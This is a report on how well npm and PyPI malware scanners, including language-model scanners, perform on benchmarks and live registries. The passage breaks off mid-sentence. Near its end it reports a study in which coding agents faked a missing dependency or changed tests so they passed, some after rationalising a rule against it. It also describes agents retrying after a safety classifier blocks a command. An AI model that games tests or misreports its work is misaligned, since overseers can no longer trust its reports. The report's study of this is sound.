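Both these tools were also in the test, so the labelling may have favoured them. If neither tool flagged the malicious lines, the experts could more easily have missed them and dropped the release. At least one of the two tools had flagged all but 68 of the 6,420 malicious releases that remained. One of the five research collections also came from Datadog, which finds malware by running GuardDog. GuardDog's recall in this test is therefore probably a little too high.

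The harmless packages in the test are the latest versions of 7,288 packages with very high download counts. Popular packages are unlikely to contain undiscovered malware. They also tend to be large and varied, so they cause more false alarms than a random sample would, according to earlier research.

### How the detectors work

OSSGadget searches a package for 133 text patterns, such as the names of command-line download tools. It searches README files and comments as well as code, so a package can look suspicious because its README contains download instructions.

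GENIE instead searches the code for data that flows from a sensitive source, such as the details of the user's machine, to a network destination. *Using CodeQL to Detect Malware in npm* (Gobbi and Kinder, 2023) proposed writing such searches from recently reported malware, so that one search matches a whole family. *GENIE* (Gobbi and Kinder, 2024) applied the idea to malware campaigns, in which the packages behave alike but have different names and slightly different code.

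GuardDog combines data tracing with simpler rules, and has a list of known legitimate install scripts that it ignores.

Packj has two modes. The static mode flags any package that uses at least one of 56 JavaScript functions that can do something sensitive, like opening a file or a network connection. The trace mode also runs the package in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records what the package does.

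The other detectors in the table are classifiers, which their developers trained on lists of package features to separate malicious packages from harmless ones. SAP uses 140 features, most of which count the files of a particular type. MalPacDetector uses 24 yes-or-no questions about security. Cerebro feeds the sequence of a package's actions into BERT, an early language model. ProfMal draws a graph of a package's behaviour from its code, then runs the package to fill in the gaps.

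Guo and colleagues rank the tools by F1, which combines precision P and recall R in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. GuardDog's F1 is 2 × 0.970 × 0.899 / (0.970 + 0.899), or 93.3%. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall. They are approximate for MalPacDetector and Cerebro, whose published figures aren't quite consistent with the full set of packages.

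| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate | Seconds per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | 97.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% | 2.5% | 2.55 |
| OSSGadget | 50.4% | 91.6% | 65.0% | 79% | 7.94 |
| GENIE | 99.8% | 46.1% | 63.1% | 0.1% | Not given |
| Packj, static | 50.4% | 98.7% | 66.7% | 86% | Not given |
| Packj, trace | 56.8% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 64% | 17.90 |
| SAP, decision tree | 99.9% | 65.6% | 79.2% | 0.1% | Not given |
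| SAP, random forest | 99.9% | 66.3% | 79.7% | 0.1% | Not given |
| SAP, XGBoost | 94.5% | 83.5% | 88.7% | 4.3% | 9.58 |
| MalPacDetector, best of three versions | 98.0% | 73.8% | 84.2% | About 2% | Not given |
| Cerebro | 99.2% | 58.8% | 73.9% | Under 1% | Not given |
| ProfMal | 97.6% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 1.7% | Not given |

Two more detectors use current language models. IntelGuard had the highest F1 in the test, 96.0%, and SocketAI had the lowest, 61.2%. The eleventh detector, EMPHunter, ranks packages instead of labeling them malicious or benign.

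F1 can be misleading here. A program that flagged every package would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 46.8% (the share of malware in the test), and an F1 of 63.8%, slightly better than GENIE's. But nobody could use that program as a gateway, while GENIE finds almost half the malware and raises only about seven false alarms in 7,288 packages.

GuardDog scans an average package in under three seconds in the timing test, although Thinkst left code scanning out of its proxy because it would take minutes to hours. Scanning 300 packages one after another for a single install would still take GuardDog about 13 minutes. A gateway can avoid most of that wait by storing its verdicts, since the contents of an npm release don't change after publication.

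### The same call in a build script and an attack

JavaScript programs can start other programs with the function `child_process.exec`. A build script might use it to start a compiler, while an attacker might use it to open a remote connection to the victim's machine. The call looks the same in both cases. Guo and colleagues describe this as a gap between what code can do (capability) and what somebody wrote it to do (intent). They explain most of the differences in the table by how each tool handles this gap.

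Packj's static mode checks only what a package is able to do. Almost any useful package reads files, starts programs or uses the network, so Packj flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless packages. Running the packages in a sandbox reduced the false alarms only to 4,656, because many harmless packages do perform sensitive operations when they run, and the sandbox records them accurately.

GENIE flags a package only when there is strong evidence of malicious intent. One of its searches finds packages that collect several different facts about the machine and send them all to the same place. Hardly any legitimate packages do that, which explains GENIE's near-perfect precision. But plenty of malware steals less data or steals it in another way, and GENIE missed more than half of the malicious packages.

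Datadog has since rebuilt GuardDog around a similar distinction. According to Datadog's *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026), the old rules were often too narrow because they fitted particular examples of malware. Version 3.0 has one set of rules for capabilities and another for signs of a threat, such as the names of files that hold passwords. It looks for places where a capability and a sign of a threat occur together, then gives the package a risk score from 0 to 10. The score depends on the most severe risk found (30%), how specific the matching code is to malware (30%), and the completeness and sophistication of the attack (together 40%). A score of 7 or more means the package is probably malicious.

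The benchmark tested an older version of GuardDog that used the previous rules, so the benchmark's results don't apply to version 3.0. Datadog now tests GuardDog every night on its own collection of malware.

### Install scripts as evidence

Guo and colleagues found that 72.21% of the malicious releases abused install scripts, counting only releases where the script was part of the attack. Including malicious releases that merely declare an install script raises the share to 81.6%.

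Few legitimate packages have install scripts. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) examined about 1.5 million npm packages and found install scripts in 2.2% of them. It found them in 362 of 14,892 popular packages (2.4%) and in 93.9% of 3,635 packages that npm had removed as malicious.

A detector that flagged every package with an install script, and no others, would have a recall of 81.6% in the benchmark. If 2.4% of the harmless packages have install scripts, as in the 2021 data, it would flag about 177 of them. Its precision would then be about 97% and its F1 about 88.5%, the same as the best of the trained classifiers in the table.

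GuardDog, as tested, was close to being that detector. Two of its 22 rules produced over 90% of its detections. One looks for suspicious web addresses, and the other, according to Datadog, identifies packages that automatically run a script before or after installation. *DONAPI* (2024) similarly found in an earlier test that 972 of GuardDog's 1,052 detections rested solely on the presence of a `scripts` entry. Guo and colleagues credit GuardDog's good balance largely to its data tracing, but the tracing seems to have contributed little.

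Although the rule isn't a bad one, GuardDog's score depends heavily on attackers continuing to use install scripts, and npm 12 gives them a reason to stop.

An install script is also weaker evidence of malware in the registry than in a test set that is almost half malicious. Zahan and colleagues found 33,249 packages with install scripts, nearly all of them presumably legitimate. They searched those scripts for suspicious words and found 74 packages, 11 of which were malicious.

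The hardest cases for code scanners are the 1,362 malicious releases (21.2% of the total) that contain no malicious JavaScript. The attack is instead a command in `package.json`, the manifest that lists a package's name, version and scripts. A tool that reads only JavaScript files has no malicious code to detect. ProfMal's graphs, for example, contain little when the attack is confined to an install script. A tool that reads the manifest finds only a short command, much like those in the legitimate development tools husky, patch-package and prisma.

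EMPHunter reads only install scripts. It groups similar ones and ranks the unusual ones first, so its developers didn't need examples of malware. In each trial it received one malicious release and 111 harmless packages. It ranked the malicious one first in 49% of trials and among the first ten in 80%. This ranking could help a reviewer decide what to read first, but a gateway that blocked the top ten would block at least nine harmless packages in each trial.

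### What turning scripts off saves and breaks

If npm had always blocked install scripts, 72% of the malicious releases in the benchmark would not have started as their authors intended. Socket wrote in July 2026 that almost every worm and credential stealer to reach npm since late 2025 ran during installation.

The lasting benefit is harder to estimate. The 21.2% with no malicious JavaScript would have done nothing. The other 51% also contained malicious code in their files, and some of it could run later. In 46.9% of all the malware, malicious code was in `index.js`, the file a program usually loads when it imports a package.

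Whether anyone would have imported those packages depends on who installed them. npm's design proposal, *Make install scripts opt-in*, notes that if a misspelled package's install script is blocked, the package does nothing until a program imports it. A developer may notice the typo before then, and build machines often install packages without ever running them. Blocking install scripts protects agents much less, because they often import and run a package within a minute of installing it.

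Blocking install scripts causes problems for a small group of packages that need them. Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* (2026) lists the main legitimate uses: bcrypt and sqlite3 compile C++ code for the user's machine, and Puppeteer downloads a browser. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) calls the number of packages that need install scripts "vanishingly small". Even so, many projects depend on one of them. The 362 popular packages that Zahan and colleagues found with install scripts each had about 1,400 direct dependents.

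The number is falling because many projects, including the build tools esbuild and Rollup, now publish ready-made binaries for each operating system as separate packages. Yarn has blocked dependencies' scripts since 2020 and pnpm since January 2025, so package authors have had some time to adapt.

npm tells the agent that the install succeeded, but the program crashes later because a compiled component is missing. The obvious fix is to approve the install script that npm skipped. This is correct for sqlite3, but if the package is malicious, it runs the attacker's script. An agent trying only to clear the error may not check whether the package is safe.

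Under npm's proposal, `npm approve-scripts` approves only the installed version by default, so the script in the next version needs a new approval. A user can also approve a package by name alone, which covers every future version, including a hijacked one. The default is better for a project that an agent maintains. The proposal also has a strict mode, in which an install fails before any script runs if any of the scripts hasn't been reviewed. An agent would then get the error while a person can still look at the package.

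### Why trained classifiers got worse

SAP's decision tree found 87% of the malware published in 2021 but only 39% of the malware from 2023. ProfMal's detection rate fell from 90% to 66% between the same years. Cerebro still found 77% of the malware from 2022, but only 27% of the malware from 2024 and 2025.

Guo and colleagues found that attackers had become less sophisticated. The average malicious release made 12.5 calls to sensitive functions in 2021 and 6.8 in 2023. The share of releases that disguised their contents with encoded text fell from 16.6% to 5.3%.

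Simple malware is hard for these classifiers to detect because it has fewer suspicious features. Reading the machine's name is ordinary behaviour unless the package also combines it with other details and sends them to an unknown recipient. SAP's decision tree caught 79.3% of the malware that both collected data and sent it away, but only 3.2% of the malware that just collected it. Later malware often consists of a single command to the operating system, and the rest of the attack runs outside the JavaScript code.

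SAP had other weaknesses. Its developers trained it on only 102 malicious packages. It also treats encoded text and certain dangerous words as warning signs, but both were more common in the benchmark's harmless packages.

Newer training data would help, but perhaps not enough. ProfMal's developers published it in 2025 and trained it on more recent malware than SAP's, yet its recall dipped in the same year. Guo and colleagues conclude that the malware had come to resemble harmless code in the features these tools measure. If so, retrained tools would still mistake some malicious packages for harmless ones, or the reverse.

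GuardDog did better, with a recall of 91% for 2024 and 2025. The researchers attribute this to rule updates, but that explanation is less convincing because they ran a single version, from about 2024, with fixed settings on malware from every year. GuardDog's developers could already have seen much of the test malware. Measuring how well rule updates work would require running the rules from 2023, when GuardDog first supported npm, on malware from 2024.

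In the study, 80.3% of the malicious releases made no attempt to hide from scanners, which the study attributes to npm not scanning packages before publication. npm has done so since July 2026, so malicious releases may not stay this simple. Detection rates for releases that did try to hide varied a lot. OSSGadget averaged 81% across eight kinds of evasion, while the average across all tools for code designed to resist analysis was 53%.

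### When a second scanner makes things worse

A gateway can combine two scanners by refusing a package if either one flags it, which raises recall, or only if both do, which normally raises precision.

GuardDog and Packj's static mode disagree on thousands of packages, and Packj is wrong in most of those cases. Blocking a package when either tool flags it catches over 600 more malicious releases than GuardDog alone, but adds about 6,000 false alarms. Precision falls from 97% to about 50%, and F1 from 93% to about 67%.

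Requiring both to agree avoids the damage but changes little else. Precision rises from 97.0% to 97.4%, and recall falls from 89.9% to 89.1%, which means about 26 fewer false alarms and about 55 more missed malicious releases. Packj flags nearly everything, so its agreement adds little information. The study nonetheless suggests this pair for teams that can't tolerate false positives. GENIE alone would suit those teams better if they can accept its much lower recall, because it raises about seven false alarms instead of about 150.

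Cerebro and MalPacDetector make a better pair. Alone, Cerebro finds 59% of the malware and MalPacDetector finds 74%. If either one can block a package, their combined F1 is 95.2%, higher than GuardDog's. Both are precise, and they check different things, so each finds much of what the other misses. SAP's decision tree and random forest use the same 140 features and miss nearly the same packages, so combining them doesn't help.

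A company still has reason to hesitate before installing Cerebro and MalPacDetector, because the 95.2% covers malware from all years and Cerebro found only about a quarter of the newest. Guo and colleagues advise teams that use trained classifiers to retrain them every quarter.

Many companies would probably run a fast scanner on every package and a slower one only on the packages the first flags. The study recommends GuardDog for the first pass. This setup keeps costs down, but it blocks a package only if both scanners flag it. The second scanner would never check the 10% of malware that GuardDog missed.

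### From the test set to a gateway

Malware made up 47% of the test set. It is far rarer among the packages that a company's agents request, and this difference changes which scanner is most useful.

Suppose one of 10,000 requested packages is malicious. GuardDog would probably flag it, along with about 246 harmless ones, so a package it flags has roughly a 0.4% chance of being malicious. GENIE has a 46% chance of catching the malicious package and would flag about ten harmless ones, so a package it flags has close to a 5% chance of being malicious. If allowing a malicious package is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, refusing a package is worthwhile when its chance of being malicious is above 1%. Refusal would then be justified for packages GENIE flags but not for those GuardDog flags, even though GuardDog's F1 is 30 points higher.

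If the gateway can offer last week's version instead, a wrong refusal does much less harm. If installing a malicious package is 999 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and a GuardDog flag is enough to justify refusing a package. A company could also use both tools, refusing packages that GENIE flags and holding those that only GuardDog flags for review.

None of these detectors has been shown to have a false-positive rate low enough for a registry. PyPI's administrators wanted at most 0.001%. The lowest rate in the table, for SAP's decision tree and random forest, is about 70 times that. A test with 7,288 harmless packages couldn't confirm a rate of 0.001%, because a single false alarm would make the rate 0.014%.

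Guo and colleagues argue that choosing popular packages makes their precision figures conservative, which is plausible for scanners that react to large amounts of code. But the choice may overstate GuardDog's precision. Kretz and Obregoso write that one of GuardDog's most common findings is a package without a description, and hardly any of npm's most popular packages lack one, while many obscure packages do. Kretz and Obregoso also stress that GuardDog's findings are hints for an expert to review, whereas the benchmark treated them as verdicts.

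Many of the malicious releases are near-copies, since attackers often publish the same code under dozens of names. A scanner that recognises the shared code gets credit for every copy. Datadog avoids this in its tests of GuardDog 3.0 by grouping similar packages and sampling from the groups.

The benchmark's most serious gap is in its coverage of hijacked releases, because most of its malware comes from packages that were malicious from the start. Sofaer, David and colleagues (2024) consider malicious updates potentially much more insidious, because they reach people who already use the package. Hijacked packages accounted for nearly all the download exposure in the Databricks data, so a benchmark that counts every release equally is a poor measure of how many users a scanner would protect.

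Hijacked releases also look different to a scanner because the attacker adds a little code to a large, legitimate package. A classifier that counts features across the whole package may barely register the change. In the axios attack, a scanner would have had to examine the new dependency. GuardDog's main rule was designed to find install scripts like the one it contained.

Comparing each release with the one before it seems better suited to this problem, since most of a hijacked release is identical to its predecessor. The benchmark didn't include a detector of this kind. *Differential Static Analysis for Detecting Malicious Updates to Open Source Packages* (Froh, Gobbi and Kinder, 2023) describes one that raised false alarms on 1.4% of npm packages on average. Endor Labs' staff and agents requested about 135 brand-new releases a day, so a 1.4% false alarm rate would give the company about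 two false alarms a day, few enough for one person to read.

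## One PyPI detector set for a registry and for a company

The npm test ran every detector with its default settings, so each got one recall and one false-positive rate. But a trained classifier normally scores each package, and its operator chooses the minimum score that raises an alarm. A lower threshold finds more malware but raises more false alarms. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) tested one detector for Python packages at two thresholds, a strict one meant for PyPI and a loose one meant for a large software company.

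### How the detector scores a release

The detector extends an open-source tool by Ladisa and colleagues, apparently the one called SAP in the npm test. It turns each package into 384 numbers. 215 of them count calls to specific functions that can do something sensitive, such as open a network connection or run a command, and 91 count files by type. Five count suspicious sequences of calls, such as reading details about the machine and then using the network. Most of the rest measure signs of encoded or scrambled text. None of the numbers depends on the author's history or the package's popularity.

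A decision tree sorts packages by applying a series of tests to these numbers, such as whether a package makes more than three network calls. XGBoost, which worked best here, builds many trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and combines them into one score. Scoring a package takes less than a second on average, so a gateway could do it before an install.

Montaruli and colleagues first used MalwareBench, a collection of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless Python packages from autumn 2023. They then collected new releases from PyPI's public feeds, 122,398 over 80 days from October 2024 and 91,949 over 37 days from the end of March 2025. After each period, they looked up which releases had appeared on OpenSSF's and PyPI's malware lists, and manually checked everything the detectors had flagged. A malicious release counted as harmless if it was neither listed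 nor flagged, so the recall figures for live data are probably a little too high.

### One detector, five thresholds

For the final test, the researchers trained the detector on MalwareBench and the first live collection, then ran it on the second live collection, which contained 216 known malicious releases. They also ran it on 1,596 releases of 584 Python packages that a multinational software company used in its products, all published in the same 37 days.

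| Maximum false-positive rate on PyPI | Malicious releases found, of 216 | False alarms on PyPI | Precision on PyPI | False alarms at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 (36%) | 35 | 69% | Not given |
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 81 | 53% | 0 |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 781 | 19% | 2 |
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 9,152 | 2% | 46 |
| 30% | 208 (96%) | 27,478 | 0.8% | 130 |

Moving from 0.1% to 1% finds 88 more malicious releases and adds 700 false alarms, about eight for each additional malicious release. Moving from 1% to 10% finds only 16 more and adds 8,371 false alarms, over 500 for each additional release found.

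Montaruli and colleagues chose a false-positive rate of 0.1% for PyPI. A reviewer doesn't know in advance which alarms are false, so they would have to read all 173. At a minute each, that would take about 33 minutes a week, more than the 20 minutes that PyPI's administrators had been willing to spend. The 81 false alarms alone would take about 15 minutes a week. The chosen rate is also ten times the 0.01% that the administrators had rejected as too high.

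The 1% setting may suit PyPI better now that it has a full-time employee handling malware reports. Reading its 961 alarms would take about three hours a week and find nearly twice as much malware. The 10% setting would take almost 30 hours a week, which is hard to justify for 16 more finds.

The 43% recall may also understate how useful the strict setting is. The 92 releases it found came from only 22 campaigns, which are groups of packages with almost the same malicious code that usually appeared within days of each other. A reviewer who confirms one package can search for its copies, and some of the 124 missed releases could have been such copies.

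### Why the company can accept the 10% setting

The company needs to check far fewer releases than the registry. At the 10% setting, it got 46 false alarms in 37 days, or 1.24 a day, which a security engineer could review in a few minutes each day.

The threshold that flagged 10% of harmless releases on PyPI flagged only 2.9% of the company's. Companies tend to use established packages, which probably look less like malware than the experiments uploaded to PyPI every day. The training data may have helped too. To avoid training on unnoticed malware, the researchers selected packages from the first live collection that scored well on a ranking of open-source projects. These could easily have included earlier releases of the company's dependencies.

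Nobody attacked any of the 584 packages during the test, so the detector's recall at the company is unknown. Its 91% recall on PyPI is a poor estimate, because many of the malicious releases there belonged to campaigns of near-identical packages. An attack on one of the company's existing dependencies would be a hijack, which a detector that counts features across the whole package could miss.

Even so, a rough calculation supports the loose setting. Compared with the 1% setting, it adds 44 false alarms in 37 days, or about 434 a year. On PyPI it found 7.4% more of the malware. If one attack a year reached the company's packages and the same percentage applied, the company would review about 5,900 more false alarms for each extra attack it caught, which would take about 98 hours at a minute each. Cleaning up after a theft of cloud credentials could easily cost more. The case for the loose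 setting is weaker if attacks are rarer than one a year or if hijacks are harder to detect.

### What rarity does to precision

In the second live collection, about 0.24% of the releases were malicious, or one in 425. MalwareBench is almost half malware. If π is the malicious share of the releases, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

IntelGuard, the highest-scoring detector in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, had a recall of 93.8% and a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Nearly half of the test set was malware, so these rates gave it a precision of 98%. Suppose it had the same recall and false-positive rate on 100,000 releases, of which 240 were malicious. It would flag 225 of the malicious releases and 1,496 of the 99,760 harmless ones, so its precision would be 225/1,721, or about 13%.

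This is only an illustration, because it combines IntelGuard's results on npm packages with the rarity of malicious packages on PyPI. But the size of the drop doesn't depend much on the details. At this rarity, IntelGuard's false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.23% for more than half of its alarms to be correct.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision for judging detectors of rare events, but warns that it can mislead if the test set contains too many of those events. Lopatkin, Mitrofanov and colleagues at the security company Positive Technologies report an extreme example in *MOLOT System Card* (2026). Their detector had a precision of 92% on Python packages and 96% on JavaScript packages in their own tests. They then ran it for two months on a company's internal copy of npm and PyPI, where it flagged about 247 of the 2,672 packages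 that developers had submitted (9.24%). Experts found that every flagged package was harmless.

Precision in that pilot was zero, but no detector could have done better if none of the packages was malicious. The false-positive rate is more useful, and amounts to about four alarms a day, which Lopatkin and colleagues consider tolerable for reviewers. Like the company test by Montaruli and colleagues, the pilot can't show how much malware the detector would catch.

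Live precision is also a poor way to compare detectors unless their recall is known. *MalGuard* had a precision of 78% in its five weeks on PyPI. *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) describes a detector that scanned over 20,000 new PyPI packages in four months. Its developers reported 32 packages, and PyPI confirmed 19, or 59%. Neither figure measures how much malware the detector missed. The precision of the detector from Montaruli and colleagues ranges from 0.8% to 69%, depending on the threshold.

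### From 95% on the benchmark to 69% on live releases

Before the researchers added live data to the training set, the detector found 95% of the malware in MalwareBench and 69% in the first live collection, both at a false-positive rate of 1%.

One likely reason is that the benchmark test was too easy. The researchers split MalwareBench into five parts and tested the detector on each part after training it on the other four. Since attackers often publish many versions of the same malware, near-copies of a test package could have been in the training data.

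Malware had also changed in the year between the benchmark and the first live collection. An earlier study of PyPI had found the malicious code in `setup.py` in 68.6% of malicious packages, compared with 38% of the 92 malicious releases that the final detector found in 2025. Adding the first live collection to the training data raised recall on the second from 71% to 83%.

The harmless packages may also explain part of the fall. If new uploads to PyPI look more suspicious than the harmless packages in MalwareBench, keeping the false-positive rate at 1% requires a stricter threshold, which misses more malware.

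This problem may be getting worse. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026), by the developer of the hexora scanner, reports that weekly releases have risen by 30% since 2025. The developer attributes the increase to AI and finds that many AI-written packages cause false alarms because they needlessly use functions that malware also uses, such as `eval` and `exec`. A threshold that gave a 1% false-positive rate in early 2025 might therefore give a higher one now. The developer also found a package that had published 392 versions in one day. If a detector wrongly flagged them all, it would raise nearly five times as many false alarms for that package as the 0.1% setting raised in total over 37 days.

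The new features also improved detection much more on the first live collection than on the benchmark. With only the original tool's features, XGBoost found 93% of the malware in MalwareBench, two percentage points less than with the full set. On the live collection, it found 44% with the original features and 68% with the full set.

Deliberate disguise is a separate weakness. When the researchers disguised the malicious code in MalwareBench without changing what it did, the detector's recall fell from 95% to 24%. Training it on samples disguised in the same ways brought recall back up to 87%, but the retrained detector found only four more malicious releases in the first live collection, 246 instead of 242.

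### GuardDog at 7% and at 90%

Montaruli and colleagues also tested GuardDog on MalwareBench and found a recall of 6.63%, compared with 89.92% in the npm test. The tests covered different registries and malware, but the largest difference was probably the threshold.

In the npm test, GuardDog ran at its default settings and flagged about 2.5% of the harmless packages. Montaruli and colleagues held every detector to a false-positive rate of 1%. GuardDog matches packages against a fairly small set of rules, so it can't be tuned as finely as a classifier with a continuous score. If the researchers ranked packages by the number of rules they matched, reaching 1% could have meant ignoring every package that matched only one or two, which would miss a lot of real malware.

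A third test suggests that the registry matters less. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* tested GuardDog on PyPI packages. GuardDog flagged 6,640 malicious packages and missed 757, a recall of about 90%. It also flagged 447 of roughly 9,600 harmless packages, or nearly 5%. GuardDog can therefore find most of the malware in a collection of Python packages if the user accepts more false alarms.

Vu and colleagues had seen the same pattern in other rule-based PyPI scanners, which became useless at finding malware once their thresholds were strict enough to reduce false alarms. For a registry, 6.63% may be the more relevant number, because a registry could not tolerate the false alarms that come with 90%. A company that reviews alarms in the background could reasonably use the default settings.

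### When an agent meets a false alarm

The study measures false alarms by the minutes it takes to review them. This makes sense when the detector alerts a security team while developers keep working. But a gateway that blocks the package interrupts the install, even if the false alarm is about a transitive dependency.

Suppose an agent starts a project that needs 30 releases the gateway hasn't judged before, and each has an independent 2.9% chance of a false alarm, the rate at the company's 10% setting. The gateway then has about a 58% chance of refusing at least one. At the 1% setting, which raised only two false alarms at the company, the chance is about 4%. The 10% setting is therefore much more acceptable for alerts than for automatic refusals, unless the gateway can offer an older version that it has already cleared.

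In the mildest case, a false alarm delays the agent a little. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which a classifier blocks commands it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent receives the reason for a refusal, and that after a false alarm it usually retries once and finds another way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops and asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present. If a package gateway had the same limits, an unattended agent that tried three versions of one wrongly flagged package in a row could lose a whole night's work.

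The agent might also substitute something for the package and report success. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents that prepare software projects to run. Each test project needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to get. With each of two existing setup programs, Repo2Run and SetupX, the project's tests passed in 15 of 16 runs. They could pass only if the agent had written a stand-in for the missing package or changed the tests.

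Telling the agent not to do this was not enough. In an earlier experiment with SetupX, agents still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs after Matter added a rule against it to the prompt. Some quoted the rule, then decided that their replacement didn't break it. A clear prohibition worked much better when agents also had a tool for reporting the problem and ending the run. In SetupX, all 16 agents then reported the missing package and none faked it. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still passed the tests until Matter also replaced the prompt, which had heavily emphasized passing them. None of the agents used the reporting tool on a control project that they could set up properly, so the tool didn't make them give up too early.

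The packages in these tests were unavailable, not refused by a gateway. An agent that reads "blocked as possible malware" might behave differently from one that can't reach a server. But it has the same incentive to produce a passing test, and a faked package can be worse than a failed task because nobody knows anything is missing. A gateway for agents should therefore give them a way to report a refusal and stop.

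Asking a person also has a drawback, because people who see many harmless requests stop reading them carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among the ordinary ones while working with the agent, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was using these results to argue for its automatic classifier, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects.

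If a reviewer upheld only 13.6% of the correct alarms about packages, the 10% setting's recall would fall from 91% to about 12%. A security engineer would probably do better than the testers, but after weeks of nothing but false alarms, they would be tempted to approve the next flagged package. The 0.1% setting found 43% of the malware on PyPI and raised no false alarms at the company, so a gateway could refuse the packages it flags without asking anyone. The 10% setting with a human reviewer would stop more malware than that only if the reviewer upheld at least 47% of the correct alarms.

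## Language models as package scanners

Scanners that rely on rules or feature counts have trouble with a function call that looks the same in a build script and in an attack. A language model can use the surrounding code to infer the call's purpose, much as a human analyst would. How well this works depends on what the model is given and how the rest of the scanner turns its answers into a verdict.

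*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* tested the detectors SocketAI and IntelGuard on the same npm packages, using the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI found 44.41% of the malware and IntelGuard found 93.82%, each with a precision of about 98%.

The study tested a version of SocketAI that the researchers rebuilt from a published description, not Socket's commercial service, in which people also check the AI's verdicts. The researchers acknowledge that Socket's own version may do better. Wenbo Guo, the study's lead author, also led the development of IntelGuard, which competes with the weaker-scoring SocketAI.

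### Two procedures for one model

Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*, described SocketAI's procedure. It handles each file in a package separately:

1. The model writes several reports on the file, covering what the code reads, where it sends data and anything unusual. Each report includes a malware score from 0 to 1.
2. The model gets the file again with its own reports and instructions to be critical. It looks for mistakes, challenges assumptions and has to justify any risk score above 0.5.
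3. The model picks the best report, improves it and gives a final score.

A package counts as malicious if any of its files scores above 0.5.

IntelGuard, presented in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026), compares new code with past attacks. To build it, the researchers collected 8,024 web pages about malicious packages and kept the 4,420 with a substantial analysis. From each page, a model extracted the malicious code, a description of its behaviour, and the analyst's reasons for calling it malicious. One entry is about a fake Amazon Web Services library that ran code hidden in an image. The analyst's reason was that legitimate software never runs the contents of an image as code.

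IntelGuard then checks a new package in four steps:

1. Ordinary program-analysis software finds each call to a sensitive function and cuts out the code that leads to it, called a slice.
2. A model summarises what the slice does.
3. The system retrieves the past cases most similar to the slice.
4. The model compares the slice with those cases and the analysts' reasons, then labels it malicious or harmless.

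One malicious slice is enough to condemn the package. The similarity score in the third step gives equal weight to the code and the summary:

similarity = 0.5 × code similarity + 0.5 × behaviour similarity

In one example, somebody had replaced a program's variable names with random text. Its code similarity to the matching case was 0.42, but its behaviour similarity was 0.93, giving a combined score of 0.675. The summary describes what the code does, so renaming the variables barely changes it.

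### Where SocketAI lost its detections

The benchmark study gives three reasons for SocketAI's low recall. The second step, a critique, leads the model to drop correct detections. The model's scores are also conservative, so real malware often scores below 0.5. Finally, the rebuilt version reads at most 20 files per package, so it can miss malicious code deep in a large package.

Retrieval can supply facts that self-criticism can't, because a model reviewing its own answers has only those answers and the same code. One npm package with a name resembling AngularJS, a popular web framework, contacted an outside address without sending any sensitive data. Without retrieved cases, GPT-4o mini classified the package as harmless. IntelGuard retrieved a past report linking the address to a typosquatting campaign and flagged the package as a result.

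But retrieval seems to explain only a small part of the 49-point gap. Guo and colleagues also tested a model without the retrieved cases, on a separate set of 1,028 malicious npm packages. It missed 44, a recall of about 96%. IntelGuard missed 24, and the rebuilt SocketAI missed more than half. The model without retrieval was apparently GPT-4o mini, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, it suggests that SocketAI's procedure missed many malicious packages that a simpler one would have caught. Retrieval helped more with false alarms, cutting the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 0.2%.

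Self-criticism can't be the whole explanation either. The rebuilt SocketAI found 87% of the malware in a Python test, and Zahan and colleagues found about 96% of their npm malware with the original procedure and GPT-4. They had mostly selected small packages, so a 20-file limit would rarely have mattered. They noticed that GPT-4 often gave a suspicious `package.json` a score between 0.25 and 0.5 and gave the high score to the source code instead. In the newer benchmark, about a fifth of the malicious releases have no malicious JavaScript. If GPT-4.1 mini scores the same way, SocketAI would miss many of these.

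Retrieval helped most when the code was disguised. GPT-4o mini alone missed 880 of 1,041 disguised malicious Python packages, while IntelGuard, which uses retrieval, missed 28. GPT-4o alone wrongly flagged 62% of the disguised harmless packages.

IntelGuard's library and the npm benchmark both drew on OSV's list of malicious packages, so some of the test malware may have resembled cases in the library. Guo and colleagues removed overlapping packages from their own tests, but near-copies could have remained. More reassuringly, IntelGuard detected 98.75% of 959 malicious Python packages published after the model's training data ended.

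### Judging a package and explaining the verdict

A gateway needs only a verdict to refuse a package, but the person or agent who wanted it also needs a reason. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) separately tested how well language models judge whether a package is malicious and how well they explain why.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and 12 open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters: Llama 3.3, Phi-4, Granite 4.0, Devstral Small, two sizes of GPT-OSS, two Qwen3 models and four Gemma models. They gave each model five kinds of prompt. The simplest contained only the question, and another added worked examples. The other three called for step-by-step reasoning, a majority vote over several answers, or a comparison of several lines of reasoning. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random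 a model's answers are.

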